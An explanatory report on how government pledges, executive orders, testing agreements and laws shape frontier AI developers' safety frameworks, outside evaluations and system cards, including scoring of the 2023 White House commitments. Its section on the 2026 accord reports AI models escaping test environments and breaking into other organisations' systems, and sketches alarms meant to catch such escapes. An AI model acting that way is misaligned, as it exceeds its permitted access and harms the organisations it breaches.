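# How government AI policy shapes frontier developers' safety frameworks, external evaluations and model documentation

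## Government instruments and the company documents they act on

Since 2023, governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have tried to influence how a small number of companies build and release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their instruments range from pledges that executives sign at the White House to laws backed by fines. Most of these instruments address the policy a company publishes on severe risks, the access it gives outside testers, and the report it releases with each new model, while few specify how to build a model.

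*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six US state bills, a chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, company commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal from the developer Anthropic. All nine texts call for developers to assess and reduce their models' risks and to write and publish a safety document. They differ in which companies and risks they cover.

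### One model release, from training to audit

Take an imaginary company, Bramble, which is preparing a model called Bramble 4.

Bramble is a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. "Most capable" is too vague for a law, so legislators count the arithmetic operations used in training. In the EU, the heaviest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 and in force since 1 January 2026, starts at ten times that number, 10²⁶, and its main duties fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the Californian threshold and about fifteen between the two. Developers seldom publish the figure, so the estimates probably miss some models. If Bramble 4 had taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations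 to train, it would have passed the EU threshold but not the Californian one. This example assumes that it took 2 × 10²⁶ and that Bramble has yearly revenue of $1 billion, so both sets of rules apply.

Before training began, Bramble published a *safety framework*, its policy for judging and managing severe risks from its models. Among real companies, Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such a document in 2025.

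A framework works by setting *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Bramble has promised that if a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until certain filters and security measures are in place. Tests do not always show clearly whether a model could give such help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule it out. The company's wording of a threshold determines whether doubt is enough to trigger it or a positive finding is required.

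Bramble's staff assess Bramble 4 through *red-teaming*, testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. In October 2023, US President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...".

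Bramble also gives outsiders *pre-release access* to the model two weeks before launch. They include a private research group and a government testing institute, a public body that evaluates advanced models. They carry out *external evaluation*, which is testing of a model, or of a developer's safeguards, by people outside the company. External evaluation is defined by who does the testing and red-teaming by the method, so the two can overlap, as when an outside team tries to break Bramble's filters.

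On launch day, Bramble publishes a *system card*, which some developers call a model card. It reports the tests, risks and safeguards. It can also include whether the model crossed a threshold and what the outside evaluators found, depending on what Bramble chose or was required to disclose.

Some months later, an auditor checks whether Bramble ran the tests its framework promised, protected Bramble 4's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and reported honestly. An *audit* is an independent check of whether a developer does what its commitments or the law require. Testers assess how dangerous the model is, which doesn't show whether the company followed its own rules.

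California enacted a narrower version in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work. The state does not require developers to hire an auditor.

### Five kinds of instrument

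Governments have acted on this paperwork in five main ways, which differ in how firmly they hold a company.

| Instrument | What the government wants | Who has a duty | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Promises on testing, security and disclosure | Nobody in law; signatories give their word | Nobody with legal powers | Reputation |
| Summit declaration | Shared aims among states, sometimes with a separate company pledge | States, politically; companies only if they sign a pledge | No regulator | Reputation and diplomatic standing |
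| Executive order | Action by government agencies | The agencies | The president or governor | For a company, nothing unless another law applies |
| Agreement with a testing institute | Access to models, often before release | The company and the institute, on the terms they agreed | The two parties | No general legal penalty; possible loss of cooperation |
| Law | Documents, incident reports and risk controls | Every company that meets the legal definition | A regulator or prosecutor | Fines or other legal penalties |

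The period began with voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made to the White House in July 2023, as reported in The Verge's *Meta, Google, and OpenAI promise the White House they’ll develop AI responsibly*. Eight more companies had joined by September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. On 29 September 2026, under President Donald Trump, six companies signed another voluntary White House accord, covering internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no stated consequences for a company that fails to comply, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*.

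Summit declarations are statements by governments, but at Seoul in May 2024 companies also signed a text of their own, which is legally a voluntary commitment with an international audience. The British government has relied more on summits and testing than on statute. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the government founded an AI Safety Institute and hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, but held back from regulating frontier development. It later renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

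The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its current name in 2026, and its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks. Outsiders may learn little from such agreements. The early ones with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing.

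Only a law can bind a company that does not volunteer. The EU combines a binding law, the AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice that developers may sign to show they comply with the Act.

A voluntary instrument can set a higher standard than a binding one. SB 53 requires developers only to disclose whether they used outside assessment, as CSIS notes, while the unenforceable 2026 accord includes a promise to have an independent outsider check the controls.

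### How an executive order reaches a company

Executive orders are directives from a president to the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014) quotes a House committee's widely accepted 1957 description, in which such orders govern officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly". An order has legal force only to the extent that it draws on a power the Constitution or Congress has given the president.

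In the leading case on presidential power, decided in 1952, the Supreme Court struck down an order by President Harry Truman because no statute or constitutional provision authorised it. Truman had told the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert the effects of a strike during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that presidential power is greatest where Congress has authorised the action, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest where the president acts against Congress's will. Later courts have relied on his opinion more than on the majority's.

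An executive order on AI can bind a company only through another legal power or the company's consent. Biden's Executive Order 14110 based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that, as the Mercatus Center explains, gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. Under it, Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to submit reports, including red-team results.

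Trump's Order 14409 of June 2026, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Under a separate clause, that part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the administration used a stronger tool, an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

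An executive order can also reach private businesses indirectly, through rules for government contractors and federal funding, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. This approach has limits. In the 1990s a federal appeals court struck down President Bill Clinton's order against contracting with employers that permanently replaced strikers, because it conflicted with labour law.

Orders are also easy to undo, because a later president can generally revoke them (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025.

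On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered a state agency to speed up the new audit laws and to convene experts on further changes, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The experts were to consider an emergency shutoff for frontier models, but the order did not itself require developers to build one.

### Four routes of influence

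A government instrument, whatever its legal force, can affect a company's documents and testing in four ways. The government can ask for a document, make it enforceable, supply a tester, or define terms that others use. One instrument may combine several of these.

When a government asks a company for a document, the company decides what to write. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and each then wrote its own. The clearest evidence that such a request had an effect would be a company without a framework publishing one soon afterwards. Companies that had already published one provide much weaker evidence.

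When a government makes a company's document enforceable, it may still let the company choose the wording, but a missed promise that once brought bad press can now bring a penalty. This gives the company a reason to keep its promises and perhaps also to make them vaguer, so researchers need to study adherence and wording separately. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into legal requirements.

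A government that tests models itself acts on the evidence behind the companies' documents. US officials expanded this testing in May 2026 through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Government testers can bring knowledge that companies lack, and Order 14409 calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. The public may see little of the result. After a White House meeting with developers on 4 August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported a new voluntary framework for government review. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

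Definitions can outlast the instrument that introduced them. Biden's order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California and New York law still use that number, although the order is no longer in force, and CSIS calls the order's threshold the reference point for most state bills. In a smaller case from late September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order placed no duty on companies, but Elon Musk agreed to rename SpaceX's AI arm, SpaceXAI, to match, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

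Companies also influence government policy. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, academics and civil society groups took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic, and the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. A match between a law and a company's framework therefore does not show which influenced the other, so the order of events is part of the evidence.

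### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Instrument | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments, seven companies | Voluntary commitment | The Verge |
| September 2023 | White House commitments, eight more companies | Voluntary commitment | The Verge |
| 30 October 2023 | Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Executive order | Federal Register |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Summit declaration | Bengio and colleagues |
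| 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | Testing institute | Ritchie and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Company pledge at a summit | CSIS |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Law | CSIS |
| August 2024 | US testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreement with a testing institute | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 January 2025 | Order 14148, revoking Order 14110 | Executive order | Congressional Research Service |
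| February 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit | Summit | CSIS |
| June 2025 | CAISI, successor to the US AI Safety Institute | Testing institute | NIST |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code under a law | CSIS |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 (signing) | Law | CSIS |
| December 2025 | Order on a national policy framework for AI | Executive order | CSIS |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act (signing) | Law | CSIS |
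| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | Summit | CSIS |
| May 2026 | US testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Agreement with a testing institute | Axios |
| By June 2026 | Illinois SB 315 (approval) | Law | CSIS |
| 2 June 2026 | Order 14409 on AI innovation and security | Executive order | White House |
| 12 June 2026 | Export control directive on Mythos and Fable | Directive under export controls | CSIS |
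| 4 August 2026 | Framework for government review of frontier models | Voluntary framework | Nolan |
| 9 September 2026 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 on AI auditors (signing) | Law | Mondaq |
| 18 September 2026 | California's Order N-9-26 | State executive order | Mondaq |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 29 September 2026 | Order on the term "super intelligence" | Executive order | Infosecurity Magazine |
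| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to make recommendations | White House task force | TechRadar |

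## Voluntary pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

The pledge that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 is three pages long. Its text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments
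3. protect the weights of unreleased models
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should and shouldn't use them
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

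The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

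Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose next model only matched GPT-4 would not have had to red-team it or report on it. For the September signatories, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which brought in companies that trailed the leaders.

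### Testing, reporting and weights

Companies promised a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" red-teaming programme for every major public release within scope, with help from independent experts. They promised to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. The text does not specify how long the testing should last, who picks the experts, or what a company should do if testers find something dangerous. It also contains no capability thresholds. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies first promised a government that they would set such thresholds.

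The reporting commitment bears most directly on system cards. For each significant new release within scope, a company was to publish its safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies had to publish results on dangerous capabilities only as far as was "responsible". This exception is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could help an attacker, but it lets the company decide what is responsible.

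Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Signatories promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who need it for their jobs, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a secure environment. They did not promise to tell the public how they did this.

The Biden administration called the pledge a "bridge to government action", and the companies said they intended to keep to it until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The pledge's wording leaves it unclear whether a state law such as SB 53 would count.

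### Turning promises into points

The pledge contains no test for whether a company has kept it, so anyone who wants to check must first create one. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a passage of the White House text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the passage describes.

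Most of the work was deciding what would earn a point. For example, the pledge commits companies "generally" to "empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues gave the point only if a company named such a team and described its resources or authority. For "protecting children", they looked for partnerships against child sexual abuse material and for tools or services that reduce the risk of misuse. A point marks a step in the right direction, whatever else the company does, so Meta earned this one through its partnerships even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

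Two researchers independently made 480 yes-or-no judgements, one for each of 30 indicators at each of 16 companies, and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team then discussed the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. They used only material that companies had released themselves by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

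Google's score for red-teaming shows how this worked. The commitment is worth three points.

- **Internal red-teaming.** A company had to separate its own red-teaming from that of outsiders and cover misuse, societal risks and national security. Google had described a company-wide red team, and its technical report on the Gemini model covered internal tests for security, safety and privacy failures. It earned the point.
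- **External red-teaming.** This required a structured exercise by outsiders, with some account of what they did. Google had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a 2023 exercise, and had worked with a small set of independent groups. It earned the point.
- **Coverage of risks.** A company had to show that it tested every area in the White House list. The Gemini report covered weapons and societal risks but left out the effects of system interaction and tool use. Google earned nothing.

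Two points out of three gave Google 67% on red-teaming. Across all eight commitments it earned 23 of 30 points, or 76.7%.

The example also shows that the scoring is blunt, since Google got the same zero for coverage as companies that had published nothing about the risks they tested. On external red-teaming, Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point by taking part in the 2023 challenge, although the pledge concerned every major release. IBM had hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models but earned nothing because it did not explain how the work was done.

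### Who scored well, and on what

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each had 66.7%. Apple came last with four points, or 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%.

| Commitment | Points available | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned every point |
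| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing with government |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI led the frontier developers with two points each |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies earned nothing |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | Half the companies earned full marks by default |
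| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Only Anthropic earned every point |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Only Google earned every point |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

The highest average score, for marking AI-generated content, is partly an artefact of the scoring. Wang and colleagues gave the full four points to each of the eight companies whose flagship models produced no audio or images. The other eight averaged about 84%, which was still the best for any commitment. The default points matter more for individual companies' scores. Inflection got four of its 11 points this way, and excluding the commitment would lower its score from 37% to 27%, while Anthropic's would fall only from 80% to 77%.

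The study gives two averages for weight security because Palantir, as far as the researchers knew, does not develop frontier models. The average is 22.9% if Palantir gets full marks by default and 17% if it gets zero. Either way, this commitment had the lowest average score. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to show that it had an insider-threat programme. Meta had said it intended to have one but gave no evidence that it had set one up. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing every security measure would help thieves. But every practice they looked for had been disclosed by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

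The public reporting scores deserve the most attention because the companies had promised to publish this information. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which also helps market them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published evaluations of severe risks such as weapons or child safety. Five (Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) published the results of adversarial testing. Google described three types of external testing in its Gemini report but gave no results. These gaps come closer to broken promises than anything else in the study. However, the July text covered only models beyond the existing frontier, so it probably didn't apply to some of the flagship models, such as Microsoft's small Phi-4.

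All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored at least 66.7%. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the September group. These are nearly the same finding, because all six Forum members signed in July. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, scored about as low as a typical September one. Membership itself earned two points out of 30, because Wang and colleagues counted the Forum as a channel for sharing information between companies. Those points account for about 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap between members and the other companies.

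### Why the scores cannot show what the pledge changed

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence. Apple said publicly that it red-teamed its models with internal and external participants, but it scored zero on red-teaming because it gave too few details. The score does not show whether its testing was thorough or superficial. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the public reporting commitment obliged companies to publish what they had done, but argue that public promises justify judging companies on public evidence. That seems a fair standard of accountability, but it means the score measures only publicly visible conduct.

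A point is also poor evidence that the pledge had an effect. Companies earned some points for things they did before they signed. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through a task force announced in 2019, and Meta's points for education and for work on society's challenges rest on documents from 2022. Other points came from separate arrangements with the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies with a point for sharing information with government, which they earned through their 2024 testing agreements with the institute. All 16 companies earned a different point by joining the institute's consortium.

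The study has no scores from before July 2023 or for similar companies that never signed, both of which a researcher would want in order to estimate the pledge's effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories did better because their business practices already fitted the commitments. That would mean good conduct led companies to sign more than the pledge improved their conduct.

In an earlier check, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies contained more evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. This broadly matches the later scores, but the earlier check also lacks a baseline.

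### The accord of September 2026

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Five of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) had also signed the 2023 pledge, and the sixth, xAI, had not. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 pledge but were not among the six. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

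The 2023 promises on red-teaming and reporting applied when a company released a model to the public, so they did little about models that caused trouble during testing. The 2026 accord covers training as well as deployment, and recent events help to explain why. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

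The accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
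2. **An internal checking team.** The company empowers a team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the controls, receives reports from everyone above, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

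Suppose Bramble, the imaginary developer, has an alarm that should sound whenever Bramble 4 tries to leave its test environment. The engineers who run the alarm belong to the first layer. The internal team tests the alarm, perhaps by staging an escape. An outside auditor then assesses it independently and finds that it misses one kind of network connection. Both reports go to the board committee, which must make sure Bramble fixes the alarm. In principle, an executive who would rather ignore the problem can't easily hide it from the directors.

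The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. There is currently no common auditor or prescribed testing method, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. Each company can presumably choose its own auditor and method, and how it chooses affects how useful the audit is.

### Measured against the lessons of 2023

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future pledges. A pledge should state precise goals and what evidence would show that a company has met them. It should fit the companies that sign it. It should also let the public verify what those companies do, for instance through a transparency report six months after signing. The researchers wanted this report partly to show whether the pledge had changed companies' behaviour.

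The accord is more precise than the 2023 text about who must check what, but it is still vague about what counts as a good result. Outside assessors check whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If Bramble had designed its alarm to detect only the crudest escapes, the alarm could pass by detecting only those. None of the four layers has a deadline, a minimum frequency for outside assessments or a definition of "independent".

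The accord fits its signatories better than the 2023 pledge did. In 2023, Palantir made nearly the same promises as OpenAI. The accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, which describes five of its six signatories well. The exception is Nvidia, which develops some models but whose main role in frontier AI is supplying chips.

Monitoring is the accord's clearest advance. In 2023 nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises, which Wang and colleagues called a key design flaw. The accord gives part of that job to an outsider and part to a board committee. However, the company sets up the arrangement they both work within, and neither reports to the government or the public.

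The accord is weaker on publication than the pledge it follows. The 2023 companies promised public reports on their models, but the accord's four layers contain no promise to publish anything, and the auditor's findings go to the board. Under the scoring rules of Wang and colleagues, a company that hired an excellent auditor and kept the report private would score zero, the same as a company that hired nobody. Outsiders can therefore follow the accord's progress only where a signatory chooses to announce a step, such as naming its auditor or the members of its board committee. Such an announcement would show that the layer exists, but outsiders would need published findings to judge how well it works.

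The accord's promise to "empower" an internal team closely resembles the 2023 promise to empower trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues could confirm that only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, had kept the earlier promise. Of the five companies that signed both documents, only Google had published enough to confirm it. The new team differs in that it checks controls on frontier models, but the earlier result suggests that a company can easily promise to give a team authority and then say little about whether it has done so.

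### The argument over self-policing

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes President Trump defending the approach by saying that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Trump also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said he expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a beginning.

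There are better arguments for a voluntary pledge than the one about complexity, which is hard to reconcile with a document that relies on outside auditors. Knowledge of how to control advanced models is changing quickly, and a pledge is easier to revise than a statute. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier House AI task force report. Voluntary measures also let companies try different methods and use the same ones across several countries, as Wang and colleagues note. With Congress at an impasse, the realistic federal alternative in September 2026 may have been no commitment at all.

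Critics doubt that companies will keep burdensome promises while they are racing one another. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in how companies compete could reduce the risks, because the harm from developers' unsafe decisions falls on the public. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. If the report is right, staff saw the problem but lacked the power to fix it. The accord's board committee might help in such a case if the warnings reach it and the directors are willing to delay a product.

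The record of the 2023 pledges gives the critics some support. Sixteen companies made public promises at the White House, and 17 months after the first of them signed, the average company could show that it had kept about half of its promises. Defenders can argue that the true figure may be higher because companies do not publish everything. That argument is much less convincing for promises to report publicly, and the accord will make it harder to test.

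Companies also had less reason to expect binding rules in 2026 than in 2023. In 2023 the White House said that the commitments were only a first step towards binding obligations, and it was already preparing an executive order. That gave companies a reason to show they could be trusted before the rules arrived. The 2026 signatories agreed only that "it may make sense" to turn their measures into law as the technology develops, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. The courts may put pressure on them sooner than legislation does. By the time of the signing, OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face incident, brought under a Californian law on computer access and fraud.

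## How the Bletchley and Seoul summits led companies to publish safety frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, but they did not promise to stop if they found any. The British government took up the question of whether to stop that autumn, as it prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In September the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

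### The request before Bletchley

Donelan's request covered nine areas of safety. On the day the companies answered, the UK government published suggested practices for each area in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues counted 42 practices and concluded that the six companies fell short of them.

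One of the nine areas, "responsible capability scaling", described what is now called a safety framework. A developer would decide ahead of time which risks to monitor, whom to notify if it found them, and what level of dangerous ability would make it slow down or pause.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, introduced this idea in 2023, not British officials, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, the same month as Donelan's request, as METR's *Published company policies* shows. The government acknowledged that several companies were already putting capability scaling into practice. It described its list as a point of reference and did not require anyone to follow it.

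At the summit, governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. It did not require companies to write or sign anything, so the earlier request probably had more effect on company documents.

### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, as the AI Seoul Summit opened, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Besides the main American developers, the signatories included Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Companies without a safety framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Anyone could therefore check this central promise by seeing which companies had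 published a framework by then.

The text has eight numbered clauses, which are reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. Four subjects matter most here:

- **Thresholds.** A company sets the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it reduced that risk. It takes advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", explains how it chose the thresholds, and gives specific examples of intolerable situations.
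- **Mitigations.** It explains how it will find and apply measures to keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights.
- **Halting.** It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy the model at all if it cannot bring the risk back below that point.
- **Outside involvement.** It considers results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate". It also explains "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess its models' risks, its framework and whether it follows that framework.

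A company could satisfy the wording on outside involvement by saying that it involves no outsiders. The promise to halt is firmer, but the company sets the threshold, measures the risk and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons.

### The halting promise in two frameworks

OpenAI and Meta turned the halting promise into quite different rules, according to excerpts collected by METR. The second version of OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. Meta commits in its framework to "stop development" if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta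 cannot reduce the risk.

Meta's wording looks closer to the Seoul text because it contains an explicit promise to stop. However, OpenAI and Meta measure danger differently. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's High level depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario.

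Suppose Bramble 4 can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and a rival's model already on the market can do the same. Under OpenAI's rule, Bramble 4 reaches High and its release has to wait for safeguards, because the baseline is fixed at 2021. Under Meta's rule, it may not reach the critical threshold, since the rival's model offers the same help. It might still reach one of Meta's lower thresholds, but Meta promises to stop development only at the critical one.

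The frameworks also differ from the Seoul text in how much detail they give about who makes decisions, which the Seoul text leaves to each company. At OpenAI, company leaders make the final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risks, but the board of directors can reverse them, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, reported in its regular *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally by June 2026.

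### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI also signed in February 2025, just before the French summit, according to MLex (2025). Until then Zhipu had been the only Chinese signatory, although the Seoul organisers had approached others. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed similar commitments in China in December 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

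Of the 20 signatories, 12 have published a framework, by the count in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |

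IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR does not count either as a framework for severe risks.

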